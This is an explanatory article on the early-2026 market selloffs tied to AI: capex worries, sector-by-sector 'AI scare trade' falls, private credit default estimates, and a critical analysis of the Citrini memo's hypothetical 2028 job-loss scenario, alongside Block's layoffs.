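On February 27, Andrew Garthwaite's team of strategists at UBS downgraded US shares as a whole to "benchmark", which means holding no more of them than a global index does. Bloomberg's *UBS Downgrades US Stocks With Policy and Valuations Among Risks* (2026) lists the reasons as risks to the dollar, high share prices, low buybacks compared with other countries, and US profits that respond less to economic growth. AI spending isn't on the list, although the hyperscalers' smaller buybacks may have contributed. UBS's wealth management division had said on February 18 that its view of the overall US market was unchanged, in *CIO's view on the overall US equity market remains unchanged* (2026). On March 2, the division's *Has AI capital spending become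 too much of a good thing?* (2026) said that fears about capex "may be exaggerated".

Other banks were also uneasy but did not predict a crash. In Bank of America's February survey of fund managers, the share who wanted companies to improve their balance sheets instead of raising capex rose from 26% to 35%, Edwards reported. "Capex too hot right now," wrote the bank's Michael Hartnett and colleagues. Lori Calvasina of RBC Capital Markets saw investors reducing risk but leaned toward thinking that enthusiasm for AI shares had been "overdone as opposed to being a bubble". Evercore still expected the S&P 500 to end the year at 7,750, well above its level at the time. Journalists such as Tangermann wrote about early signs of trouble, a much gloomier view than most of these analysts gave their clients.

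### The case for spending more

Huang's argument that "compute is revenues" was the most direct reply to the fear. It is plausible when customers are waiting for capacity, and Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said they were. *Amazon Defends Massive AI Spending, Says New AWS Capacity Being Monetized Quickly* (Gairola, 2026) reported that he told analysts new capacity was in use as soon as the company switched it on. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business had grown 24%, the fastest rate in 13 quarters. Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown 48%, and its backlog of signed cloud contracts had risen from $155 billion to $240 billion in a single quarter, according to VectorShift. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, denied that the company was on a "quixotic top-line grab", or chasing revenue for its own sake.

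Data centers can be full at today's prices and still not earn back the cost of their equipment over its whole life. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025 while the cost of running its models quadrupled, partly because it had to buy extra capacity at short notice. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, when the company had been aiming for 46%. Huang was right that more computing power brought in more revenue, but each dollar OpenAI earned left less to pay for everything else.

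Executives also argued that spending too little was the greater risk. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said so in July 2024, in a remark quoted in Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, and Altman said much the same about OpenAI in November 2025. Todd Morgan, chairman of Bel Air Investment Advisors, thought they meant it. He said in S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026) that technology leaders were "worried that if they don't spend, they're in trouble". Although Jensen warned of danger, he agreed that these companies strategically needed to invest as fast as possible.

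Even if executives were right that they had to spend, investors could still be right to pay less for the shares. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year and would lose $40 billion of it to rivals if it didn't build data centers. Spending $30 billion a year to prevent the loss makes sense, because it leaves the company with $70 billion instead of $60 billion. But its shareholders are still $30 billion a year worse off than before the race began.

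## The fear that AI would replace software and service companies

While some investors doubted that AI would earn enough to pay for the data centers, others were selling shares in companies that they feared would lose business to AI. In the first two weeks of February, the selling spread from software to insurance, wealth management, property and trucking. Product announcements set off most of the sell-offs, and some of the products were much less threatening than the falls in share prices suggested.

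### Software, legal and data companies

On Friday, January 30, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released 11 plugins for Cowork, its AI agent for office work. A plugin adapts Claude to a particular job, such as sales, finance or legal work. The legal plugin reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance, according to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*. Anthropic told users that licensed attorneys should review all of the plugin's output.

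The big fall came on Tuesday, February 3, when software, financial services and asset management shares lost $285 billion in value, according to Easton, Ren and Reinicke in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*. A Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell 6%. Companies that sell legal and financial information fell further. London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, fell nearly 13%, according to Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). LegalZoom, an online legal services company, fell nearly 20%, Goodman reported in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

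The plugin overlapped with only part of what these companies sell. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* points out that the plugin was unrelated to legal research, the core of the legal businesses at Thomson Reuters and RELX. According to Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, the plugin mainly threatened Thomson Reuters' newer software for automating legal tasks.

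Investors had also started selling before the plugins came out. A widely followed fund that tracks US software shares fell for eight trading days in a row, from January 27 through February 5. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, reported that the companies in the fund lost almost $1 trillion over seven days. They described the trigger as "innocuous on its face", but noted that Anthropic's coding tools had already helped transform software development over the previous year. KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader expected the same to happen elsewhere, and wrote that after legal technology "it might be sales or marketing or finance". Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at Jonestrading, did not think investors were overreacting.

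Investors also sold shares in security software companies after Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, which finds and patches flaws in software, on February 20, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*.

### Insurance brokers and wealth managers

Insurance brokers' shares fell on Monday, February 9, after Insurify, an online insurance agent, announced an app inside ChatGPT that compares car insurance rates. The S&P 500's insurance companies dropped 3.9% as a group (Hughes, 2026, *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*). Insurify had launched the app on February 3, so investors were reacting to the publicity rather than the launch.

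News also came that day that OpenAI had approved an app from Tuio, a Spanish insurer, that gives personalized home insurance quotes in ChatGPT. Divine noted in *Stock Shock* that Americans couldn't use Tuio's app and that neither app let people buy a policy inside the chatbot.

Investors feared that customers would stop using brokers if a chatbot could find and compare policies for them. But the large brokers mostly arrange complicated cover for businesses, while Insurify's app was for drivers. Cindy Chen, an analyst at CreditSights, told Ross (2026) that investors were probably worrying about later AI tools that might reach the brokers' main business. Insurify's co-chief executive, Giorgos Zacharia, thought the sell-off might be an "overreaction". Gallagher, one of the brokers, told investors in March that only about $200 million of the premiums it handled were more susceptible to AI. Tracy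 Dolin-Benguigui of Wolfe Research estimated that the commissions on those premiums made up about 1% of Gallagher's revenue.

Wealth managers' stocks fell on February 10 after the startup Altruist added tax planning to Hazel, its AI platform. The tool reads a client's tax returns, pay stubs and account statements and helps plan a tax strategy, according to Altruist's *Hazel can now transform complex returns into personalized tax insights in minutes* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026) describes the tool, apparently by mistake, as creating pay stubs and account statements.

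Altruist sells Hazel to financial advisers rather than offering it to households as a replacement for them, but it could still hurt the industry's profits. Altruist's chief executive, Jason Wenk, said Hazel "expands what a single advisor can handle", and if every adviser can take on more clients, competition may push fees down. Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence thought investors were focusing on lower fees and on firms losing market share. Wilma Burdis, an analyst at Raymond James, whose own shares fell, called the selling "completely overblown" because people want to trust their money to a person.

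### Property and logistics companies

Shares in commercial property firms fell on February 11 without any clear trigger. Freund and Bonilla Ramos, in *Real estate services stocks sink in latest ‘AI scare trade’*, quoted Brendan Lynch of Barclays, who thought the fall looked "excessive given limited news flow". Part of the worry was that if AI reduced the number of office workers, companies would rent less office space. Bob Sulentic, chief executive of the property firm CBRE, replied on an earnings call the next day that any such decline would be a "long-term trend to unfold".

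On February 12, Algorhythm Holdings, a Florida company that had mainly sold karaoke machines until the previous August, announced that its SemiCab platform was helping customers handle 300% to 400% more freight without a matching increase in staff. The announcement triggered a 6.6% fall in an index of US trucking companies, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*.

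Algorhythm had less than $2 million in sales in its last reported quarter. According to Dezember and Berger in *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks*, it had no software clients in the United States yet and was worth under $3 million, though SupplyChainBrain gives its value as $6 million. Its chief executive, Gary Atkinson, said he could never have imagined such a reaction and compared it to "David versus Goliath".

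Freight brokers, which match truckers with companies that have goods to move, were among the hardest hit. Ariel Rosa of Citigroup doubted that Algorhythm would be the one to disrupt them but thought somebody would probably try. The broker C.H. Robinson said it expected AI to improve its performance.

The main falls at the close of each day were:

| Date | Trigger | Falls | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
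| February 3 | Anthropic's legal plugin | Thomson Reuters 16%, RELX 14%, Wolters Kluwer 13% | Morningstar |
| February 9 | Insurify's and Tuio's ChatGPT apps | Willis Towers Watson 12%, Gallagher 9.9%, Aon 9.3% | Hughes |
| February 10 | Altruist's tax-planning tool | Raymond James 8.8%, LPL 8.3%, Charles Schwab 7.4% | ThinkAdvisor |
| February 11 | No clear trigger | Cushman & Wakefield 14%, CBRE 12%, Jones Lang LaSalle 12% | Freund and Bonilla Ramos |
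| February 12 | Algorhythm's press release | Landstar 16%, C.H. Robinson 15%, Kuehne + Nagel 13% | SupplyChainBrain |

Divine gives the figures for Gallagher and Aon the other way round.

Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said such small announcements moved prices so much because investors had changed what they were looking for. For most of the previous three years, they had asked how AI could make a business more efficient, but now they were "hunting for potential losers" (Nazareth, *Nasdaq 100 sinks 2% as AI jitters roil Wall Street*). Falling prices also led to more selling, according to Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson. Some groups of stocks recovered quickly, and by February 10 the software fund had risen 7.2% in three days.

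### How AI could take their revenue

JPMorgan analyst Toby Ogg said one risk to software companies was that customers might build their own replacements for the products they buy. Anthropic's plugins made this easier to imagine, because teams could adapt them in plain language without writing code, as Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) reported. Many companies would still rather pay a supplier than maintain their own software and take responsibility for its mistakes.

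Even those companies could win a discount by threatening to build a substitute. Suppose a software company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $80 million. If its customers negotiate an average discount of 10%, revenue falls to $90 million but costs hardly change, so profit falls by half, from $20 million to $10 million, with no change in the number of customers.

Software companies often charge for each employee who uses a product, so they can lose income when their customers cut jobs. After Block's layoffs, a supplier that charged a fixed fee for each Block employee would lose about 40% of its income from Block, even if Block was happy with the software and had found no AI replacement for it. Suppliers hoped to make more money by selling AI features, but early results were often disappointing. Microsoft had 15 million paying users for its Copilot assistant, out of hundreds of millions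 of users overall.

AI also makes it cheaper for new competitors to enter a market, since a small team can write software that once needed a large one. After Anthropic released its plugins, independent developers quickly added others that did the work of existing business software. The newcomers were vulnerable too, because firms like Legora, a legal AI startup, relied on models from developers such as Anthropic, which was now competing with them. Investors had valued Legora at $1.8 billion and its rival Harvey at $5 billion. Established software companies argued that they had an advantage because they already stored their customers' data and could let AI use it securely.

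Brokers earn their commissions partly because insurance and freight prices are hard to compare. Raphaël Vullierme, whose company WaniWani supplied the technology for Tuio's app, told Divine that a buyer's AI agent and an insurer's AI agent could now work out a custom policy without a person involved. He expected this to matter for complicated business insurance only in the longer run.

### Lower profits or a lower price for profits

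Few of these companies had reported losing business to AI. Ford and Reinicke noted that two leading software makers, ServiceNow and Salesforce, had not missed earnings forecasts or told investors that they were losing customers to AI. Choe reported that Adam Foroughi, chief executive of AppLovin, told analysts there was "a real disconnect between market sentiment and the reality of our business". AppLovin's shares fell on February 12 despite strong results.

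A company's share price is its earnings per share multiplied by the price investors pay for each dollar of earnings. If a company earns $5 a share and investors pay 30 times earnings, the share costs $150. A 10% cut in earnings lowers the price to $135 if investors still pay 30 times. If they pay only 21 times, the price falls to $105 with no change in earnings. Software shares seem to have fallen in February mostly because investors paid less for each dollar of earnings.

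Investors paid less because they doubted companies' profits many years ahead. Ogg said investors' main concerns were about the years well beyond the usual three-year forecasts. UBS's *What do AI disintermediation risks mean for credit markets?* mentions uncertainty about "terminal value", which is the value today of the profits a company will make after the period analysts forecast in detail.

Suppose a mature software company will earn $100 million next year, investors expect earnings to grow 5% a year forever, and they discount future money at 10% a year. The company is worth $2 billion, and only about $260 million of that comes from the first three years. If AI made earnings shrink by 5% a year after the third year, the company would be worth about $785 million. If investors see a 50% chance of that happening, the company's value falls 30% to about $1.39 billion, even if analysts' three-year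 forecasts stay the same.

UBS reported in late February that software stocks in the S&P 500 had fallen nearly 30% from their high in the fall of 2025. Under some assumptions, a fall of that size would only have required investors to think the companies were as likely to decline slowly as to keep growing.

The falls on February 3 were also too broad for a legal plugin to explain directly. RELX and Wolters Kluwer earned only 10% to 13% of their operating profit from legal work, according to Morningstar, yet their shares fell 14% and 13%. Even losing all their legal business would barely account for those falls, so investors must also have been worried about the companies' other products. Thomson Reuters earned 45% of its profit from legal work, and its 16% fall was equivalent to losing about a third of that business. Morningstar left its valuations of all three companies unchanged.

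Software companies showed some signs of weaker business. Easton and colleagues reported that 71% of those in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue forecasts so far that earnings season, compared with 85% of technology companies as a whole. The gap could reflect competition from AI or ordinary caution among customers.

### Why lenders fell too

Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds rather than by banks or public bond markets. Many of the borrowers are software companies that private equity firms bought partly with borrowed money. Business development companies are a type of fund that lends to businesses. Barclays estimated that software made up about 20% of their investments, up from roughly 10% in 2016, according to Invezz's *Why Anthropic’s new Claude plugins sparked global selloff in software stocks*. Bloomberg's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for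 AI* (2026) reports that UBS's analysts thought as much as 35% of the $1.7 trillion private credit market was exposed to disruption by AI.

Lenders to software companies had counted on customers renewing their subscriptions. A software company may have little of value to offer as security for a loan besides its code and its customers, whereas a manufacturer can offer its factory. Valens Research argued that AI was making it harder to prove that those customers would stay.

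Suppose a software company has $100 million of revenue, $70 million of costs and a $200 million loan at 10% interest. That leaves $30 million to pay $20 million of interest. If some customers don't renew and revenue falls 10% while costs stay the same, the company has only $20 million left, just enough to pay the interest. It also has to repay or replace the loan when it comes due, and a new lender will want to know whether the remaining customers will still be there in five years.

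Investors therefore sold shares in the lenders along with those of the software companies. On February 3 the shares of Ares, KKR and TPG each fell more than 10% at one point. A week later Ares's chief executive, Michael Arougheti, told investors that his company had been weighing the risks of AI across its portfolio for more than five years. He called it "quite odd" that public markets had only just noticed them. By then Ares and several other firms had recovered the previous week's losses.

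Worries returned later in the month when Blue Owl permanently stopped withdrawals from one of its private credit funds and sold assets. Its market value dropped by $2.4 billion, according to Financial Planning's *Private credit fears deepen with UBS warning of 15% defaults*. AP's *U.S. stocks sink and oil prices rise as worries about AI* (2026) attributes Blue Owl's 6% fall and Apollo's 8.6% fall on February 27 to the same worry. The collapse of the British mortgage lender Market Financial Solutions also weighed on Apollo that day, according to *Stocks finish week on lower note as software disruption intensifies* (2026), so AI was probably not the only reason for Apollo's fall.

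### UBS's warning about loan and bond prices

Matthew Mish, head of credit strategy at UBS, gave the most detailed warning about these debts. In a February 11 note, his team estimated how much defaults would rise by late 2026 in private credit and leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. CNBC's *AI disruption could hit credit markets next, UBS analyst says* (2026) converts the estimates into $75 billion to $120 billion of new defaults. The top of that range is roughly 2.5% of a $1.5 trillion leveraged loan market plus 4% of a $2 trillion private credit market. Mish was most concerned about software and data companies that private equity firms owned and had loaded with debt. He thought that financially stronger companies such as Salesforce and Adobe could use AI to fend off challengers.

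His team also warned that credit spreads "do not yet fully discount higher default risk", particularly for heavily indebted US companies. A spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over what the US government pays, and it should cover the losses lenders expect. On February 19 the spread on high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with weak credit ratings, was 2.71 percentage points, according to MUFG's *AI Disruption Fears Rolling Through Business Models and Markets* (2026). For technology companies in that market it was 4.13 points, up from 2.56 in September. The rise showed that bond investors had reacted to the risk, but there was disagreement over whether they had reacted enough.

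UBS raised its worst-case estimates during the month. These are the highest default rates it thought possible if AI disrupted borrowers quickly and severely:

| | February 2 | February 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit | 13% | 15% |
| Leveraged loans | 8% | 10% |
| High-yield bonds | 4% | 6% |

Bloomberg's *UBS Now Sees Private Credit Defaults Reaching 15% in Worst Case* (2026) swaps the rates for leveraged loans and high-yield bonds, but Financial Planning and Bloomberg's earlier report both give them as shown here.

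If 4% of high-yield bonds defaulted in a year and investors recovered 40% of their money on those bonds, they would lose about $2.40 for every $100 invested, which the spread of 2.71 points would just cover. At a default rate of 6%, they would lose about $3.60, more than the spread would cover. But investors had no reason to price bonds as if the worst case were certain, and Mish told CNBC that his team was "not yet calling for" that outcome.

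Private credit default rates were then between 3% and 5%, so a 15% rate would have been at least three times as high. Arougheti called the estimate "absolutely wrong" and "irresponsible" in an interview on March 3, according to Bloomberg's *Arougheti Calls 15% Private Debt Default Forecast ‘Wrong’* (2026). Daniel Loeb, who was about to start a lending fund of his own, expected many software loans to lose value but didn't expect anything like a bank run. Banks can get into trouble because depositors can withdraw money at any time, while loans take years to repay. Loeb said private lenders had done better at matching the timing of withdrawals and repayments.

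Mish's team also described how the damage could spread to the companies building AI. If enough weak borrowers defaulted, lenders might charge strong companies more as well, including the technology companies borrowing to build data centers. The strategists thought this less likely, but warned that it could reduce capital spending and "ultimately the AI boom itself". The Citrini scenario included a similar chain of defaults.

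## The fear that AI would replace workers and cut consumer spending

The best-known account of the jobs fear is the Citrini scenario, which Citrini (2026) says is not a prediction. The memo ends by saying that some of the events in it certainly won't happen. It explores the possibility, which investors had mostly ignored, that AI could do everything its backers hoped for and still be bad for share prices.

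James van Geelen founded Citrini Research in 2023, according to Fortune (2026). The firm sells investment research through an online newsletter. Alap Shah contributed the idea for the memo and wrote two companion pieces. He is an AI entrepreneur, investor and former Citadel analyst, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

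Citrini wrote the memo as a history of the crisis, dated June 30, 2028. In this scenario, US unemployment is 10.2% by that date and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a peak of almost 8,000 in October 2026. That would leave the index at about 4,960, 28% below its actual level at the end of February 2026.

### From layoffs to lower sales

Citrini's scenario begins with problems that investors in software companies already feared. Customers win discounts by threatening to build their own software, and they cancel licenses when they cut staff. The software companies then cut their own staff and spend the savings on AI. In the scenario, for example, ServiceNow lays off 15% of its workforce in October 2026.

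In Citrini's scenario, the companies that AI threatens most adopt it fastest, because their shares have fallen by 40% to 60% and they see no other way to protect their profits. Citrini contrasted them with Kodak and Blockbuster, which it said had resisted new technology and died slowly. Each company in the scenario acts sensibly, but the people it lays off are other companies' customers.

In Citrini's scenario, by 2027 people also have AI agents that compare prices for them, renegotiate their subscriptions and avoid credit cards, which cost merchants 2% to 3% of each sale. Businesses that relied on customers' habit or impatience lose their profit margins. The main example is DoorDash, the food delivery company, since an agent can check twenty delivery apps as easily as one. American Express is hurt both because agents find cheaper ways to pay and because many of its well-paid cardholders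 lose their jobs.

Most of the office workers who lose their jobs find other work, but for much less money. One product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. As more people make the same move, they push down pay for people already doing that kind of work. People who still have office jobs save more in case they lose them too. Companies that sell to consumers then lose sales, cut staff to protect their profits, and buy more AI.

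Citrini called this "a feedback loop with no natural brake". Ordinary recessions tend to correct themselves. When builders put up too many houses, for instance, they stop building, interest rates fall, and eventually building starts again. But a weak economy wouldn't make AI less capable, so companies would still have a reason to replace people.

The loop would keep going by itself forever only if each round of cuts were at least as large as the last, and Citrini didn't estimate how large each round would be. Suppose companies cut $1 of pay, the lost sales lead other companies to cut 50 cents, and those cuts lead to another 25 cents. If the rounds keep halving, they add up to $2. If each round is 90% as large as the one before, they add up to $10. Even with shrinking rounds, job losses could keep growing if AI kept improving, but the improvements would be causing them more than the loop.

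Citrini also anticipated the objection that new technology has always created new jobs. It accepted that this had been true for two centuries. For example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. But Citrini argued that those new jobs all needed people, whereas AI could also do most of the jobs it created. This is probably the scenario's most important assumption, and Citrini supported it with a description of future AI rather than with evidence.

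### From software loans to mortgages

The imagined crisis spreads from jobs to finance over about a year:

- April 2027: Moody's downgrades $18 billion of debt at 14 software companies.
- Second quarter of 2027: the economy is in recession.
- Third quarter of 2027: new claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000, the most since April 2020. Software companies start to default.
- September 2027: Zendesk, which makes customer service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Its lenders now value the loan at 58 cents on the dollar.
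- November 2027: regulators tighten the rules for life insurers that hold private loans, and the stock market crashes.
- June 2028: home prices are down 11% from a year earlier in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin.

Citrini agreed with lenders such as Loeb that a run on private credit funds would be difficult, because investors commit their money for seven to ten years. It thought life insurance was the weak point. Apollo, KKR and Brookfield each bought a life insurer. In the scenario, customers pay the insurer for annuities, which promise regular income later in life, and the insurer invests that money in its parent company's loans.

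Insurers have little capital of their own to absorb losses. Suppose an insurer has $100 of assets, owes $92 to its customers and has the other $8 as capital. If $10 of its assets are software loans, and these fall to 58 cents on the dollar, it loses $4.20, more than half of its capital, even if the other $90 of assets hold their value. If regulators then require more capital against such loans, the insurer has to raise money or sell loans when few people want to buy them.

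The last link in the scenario is the $13 trillion US mortgage market. The borrowers have excellent credit records and made 20% down payments, but they can no longer earn what they did when they took out the loan. Before the 2008 crisis, by contrast, lenders gave mortgages to many people who couldn't afford them. The scenario stops short of a full mortgage crisis, with late payments rising in a few cities with many technology and finance workers but remaining well below 2008 levels. If mortgages did fail widely, Citrini expected the S&P 500 to fall 57% in total, to about 3,500.

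In the memo, the government has trouble helping because it depends on taxing people's pay. Workers' share of national income drops from 56% in 2024 to 46%, and federal revenue runs 12% below official projections just as more people need support. Lower interest rates make borrowing cheaper but don't give companies more reason to hire. Politicians argue about payments to displaced workers, partly funded by a tax on AI computing, but have passed nothing by the end.

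### The arithmetic of one company

Citrini used an invented company to explain why AI spending might not fall along with the rest of the economy. A drop in that spending would slow the layoffs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $100 million | $70 million |
| AI | $5 million | $20 million |
| Total | $105 million | $90 million |

The company quadruples its AI budget while its total costs fall by 14%. It funds the increase by cutting payroll, so it can keep buying AI even when sales are weak. Of the $30 million it saves on pay, half goes to AI suppliers and the other half can go to its owners or toward lower prices.

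In this example, AI costs 50 cents for every dollar of pay that it replaces. Elsewhere in the memo, an AI agent that costs $200 a month does the work of a product manager on $180,000 a year, or little more than one cent per dollar. The companies building data centers would need to earn roughly $171 billion a year to recover one year's capex, if the equipment lasted five years. If all of that came from replacing workers at 50 cents per dollar, employers would have to cut at least $342 billion of pay. At the lower price, they would have to cut nearly $13 trillion, which is close to the total of all US wages and salaries.

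If AI were very cheap, the fears about jobs and data center spending could both come true. Citrini assumed that they wouldn't both happen. In its scenario, Nvidia still reports record revenue, and the hyperscalers spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. That is not much more than they had already planned for 2026.

The $30 million that workers lose also goes to people who can spend it, such as the employees and shareholders of AI suppliers. Citrini wrote instead of "Ghost GDP", output that counts in the national accounts but never reaches the rest of the economy, because machines don't buy anything. The effect on total spending depends on how much of the money each group spends. Total spending falls by $15 million if the laid-off workers would have spent 90% of the money and the people who receive it instead spend 40%, but it doesn't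 fall if both groups spend 90%.

The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thought that AI could cause a recession only if the workers or companies that lost out had a lot of debt. They might then have to cut their spending by much more than the winners increased theirs. Krugman saw no evidence that they had that much debt, though he accepted that Citrini could be right about how disruptive AI would be. On this view, the scenario depends on its chapters about loans and mortgages, because without them the layoffs would mostly move money from some people to others.

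### How much spending would fall

Citrini estimated that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending, which is spending on things people can put off or do without, such as vacations and restaurant meals, by about 3% to 4%. It also estimated that white-collar workers held 50% of jobs and did about 75% of this spending.

Those shares aren't enough to produce the result. If 2% of white-collar workers lost their jobs and stopped all discretionary spending, total discretionary spending would fall by 1.5% (2% of 75%).

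Fear among people who kept their jobs could make up the difference. If they cut their discretionary spending by 2% to 3.4%, the total would fall by 3% to 4%. Citrini described them as spending less but didn't give an amount.

The fall would also be larger if the layoffs hit the highest earners. Citrini said the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs, so 2% of their jobs is 1% of all jobs, which equals a tenth of the jobs held by the top 10%. If all the layoffs came from that top group, the people laid off would account for about 5% of consumer spending. They would have to cut their spending by 60% to 80% to produce Citrini's number, assuming discretionary spending is split the same way. Real layoffs would also include many office workers on ordinary pay, so this looks like an upper limit on the direct effect.

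By June 2028 the scenario's job losses are far greater than 2%. The US labor force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was a little over 4% in early 2026, so a rate of 10.2% means about 10 million more people out of work. If they were all office workers, about one in eight office jobs would be gone, and at Citrini's ratio, discretionary spending would fall by roughly a fifth to a quarter. This doesn't include people who, like the product manager, found new work at lower pay.

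Citrini gave no sources for its spending shares. Moody's Analytics had published a similar estimate in 2025, that the top 10% of earners did about half of all spending. Spending is split much more evenly in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, where the top 20% of households account for about 40%, compared with Citrini's 65%. The survey probably misses some of what rich households spend, but if it is more accurate than Citrini's figures, layoffs among high earners would do less damage than Citrini supposed.

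The memo's other inputs range from real deals to pure invention:

| Input | Citrini's version | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zendesk's 2022 sale to private equity firms | $10.2 billion, with a $5 billion loan | Real deal |
| Private lenders' life insurers | Athene, Global Atlantic and American Equity | Real acquisitions |
| Size of private credit in 2026 | More than $2.5 trillion | Estimate, well above UBS's $1.7 trillion |
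| White-collar share of discretionary spending | About 75% | No source given |
| Top 10% of earners' share of all spending | More than 50% | No source given, and other estimates vary |
| Effect of losing 2% of white-collar jobs | 3% to 4% less discretionary spending | Assumed |
| One company's switch from staff to AI | $30 million less on pay, $15 million more on AI | Invented example |
| Defaults, unemployment and home prices in 2027 and 2028 | As in the timeline above | Invented |

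Citrini also included made-up headlines throughout the text and credited them to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. The headlines appear alongside real companies and real loans and make the story more vivid, but they add no evidence.

### The market on February 23

Citrini published the memo on a Sunday. On Monday the Dow fell 822 points, and The Wall Street Journal ran a story about the "Viral Doomsday Report" on the front page of its website, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that shares the memo's title, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

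Small (2026) wrote in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that many stocks named in the memo had fallen sharply, and immediately afterward mentioned Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM. But Citrini didn't name any of those four companies. Some of the other companies whose stocks fell had also been in the news for different reasons.

| Company | Fall on February 23 | In the memo? | Other recent news |
|---|---|---|---|
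| IBM | 13% | No | Anthropic said its tools could handle Cobol |
| CrowdStrike and Zscaler | More than 9% each | No | Anthropic had announced a security tool on February 20 |
| Datadog | More than 9% | No | Wider selling of software shares |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | Wider selling of financial shares |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | None reported |

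IBM's stock had its worst day since 2000. Many banks and governments still use Cobol, an old programming language that is a core part of IBM's older business, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). KKR and Blackstone shares had started falling the week before, after the news about Blue Owl, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. Small also mentioned uncertainty about trade policy, which affected the whole market.

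The falls in American Express and DoorDash shares are the best evidence that the memo itself moved prices, because Citrini had written about both companies at length and given specific reasons why AI would hurt them. Visa and Mastercard, which it also named, fell too. American Express had its worst day since April, according to a CNN report quoted in *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence, erratic trade policy* (2026), a post on the blog Observational Epidemiology. The blogger thought it absurd that traders had panicked over "a citation-free piece of fan fiction" after ignoring real threats to the economy.

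A story can lower a share price without containing any new facts if it makes investors think a bad outcome is more likely. If investors thought American Express would lose 70% of its value in a crisis like Citrini's, they would have had to raise their estimate of the chance of such a crisis by only about 10 percentage points to justify the 7.2% fall. That is still a large change to make over a weekend because of a piece of fiction. Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, and thought the timing of that broadcast had added to its impact. Citrini's memo likewise came after investors had been selling shares over AI for weeks.

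The memo included no statement about whether Citrini or Shah had bet for or against the companies it named. Readers had good reason to want one, since anyone who had bet against American Express or DoorDash would have made money that Monday. The lack of a statement isn't evidence that either had made such a bet.

Citrini's later posts suggest the firm was not generally pessimistic about AI shares. On March 12 it recommended makers of optical parts for data centers and reported that a group of these shares it followed had gained 35% since the start of the year. In another post that spring, it argued that investors had been too quick to sell companies whose software monitors other software, which is Datadog's business.

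Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days of the memo, Fortune reported. In an April 5 post about the Strait of Hormuz, Van Geelen's firm joked that its hypothetical scenarios sometimes led to death threats, though "only semi-credible ones".

### Matt Shumer's essay

Earlier that month, readers had shared another alarming essay about office jobs, *Something Big Is Happening* by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup. Shumer described leaving his laptop and returning to find that AI had finished his code, and said a friend's law firm was using AI in place of junior lawyers.

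Advisor Perspectives' *AI panic ignores important evidence* (2026) criticizes the essay for relying on such stories. The 4,783-word essay cited no data showing that AI would soon put millions of office workers out of work. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but Shumer's stories could still be accurate. Coding tools had improved quickly, and a programmer would have noticed this long before it appeared in employment statistics. The harder question was whether AI would improve as quickly in jobs where checking the work is harder than running a program.

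### Block's layoffs

On February 26, four days after Citrini published its memo, Block announced layoffs, which gave people worried about office jobs a real example. Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team could now do the company's work using AI tools, and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

The 16.8% rise in Block's shares is weak evidence that Dorsey was right about AI. If the more than 4,000 people Block laid off each cost it $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, it would save about $1 billion a year. Investors would welcome such savings whether or not AI had made them possible.

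The rise in Block's share price resembles the first stage of the Citrini scenario, in which layoffs raise profits and share prices. Block's shareholders keep the savings, while the losses fall on the laid-off workers and the businesses that sell or lend to them. This may be why investors bought Block's shares and sold those of banks and card companies on the same news.

Overhiring is the main alternative explanation for the layoffs. Block's annual reports show that it had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023. Even after the layoffs, it would have around 6,000, over 50% more than in 2019. Dorsey had already been trying to shrink the company. In November 2023 he capped its workforce at 12,000, and in March 2025 he cut 931 jobs and told staff the purpose was not to replace people with AI. He had also overhired at Twitter, writing in 2022 that he had grown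 that company too quickly.

Dorsey also had reasons to emphasize AI. A chief executive sounds more farsighted if he says that new technology has made 4,000 jobs unnecessary than if he says he should never have created them. Block's share price was still far below its 2021 peak, so he was probably under pressure to cut costs anyway. He also predicted that most other companies would soon do the same, which made his drastic decision look as if it were just ahead of a trend.

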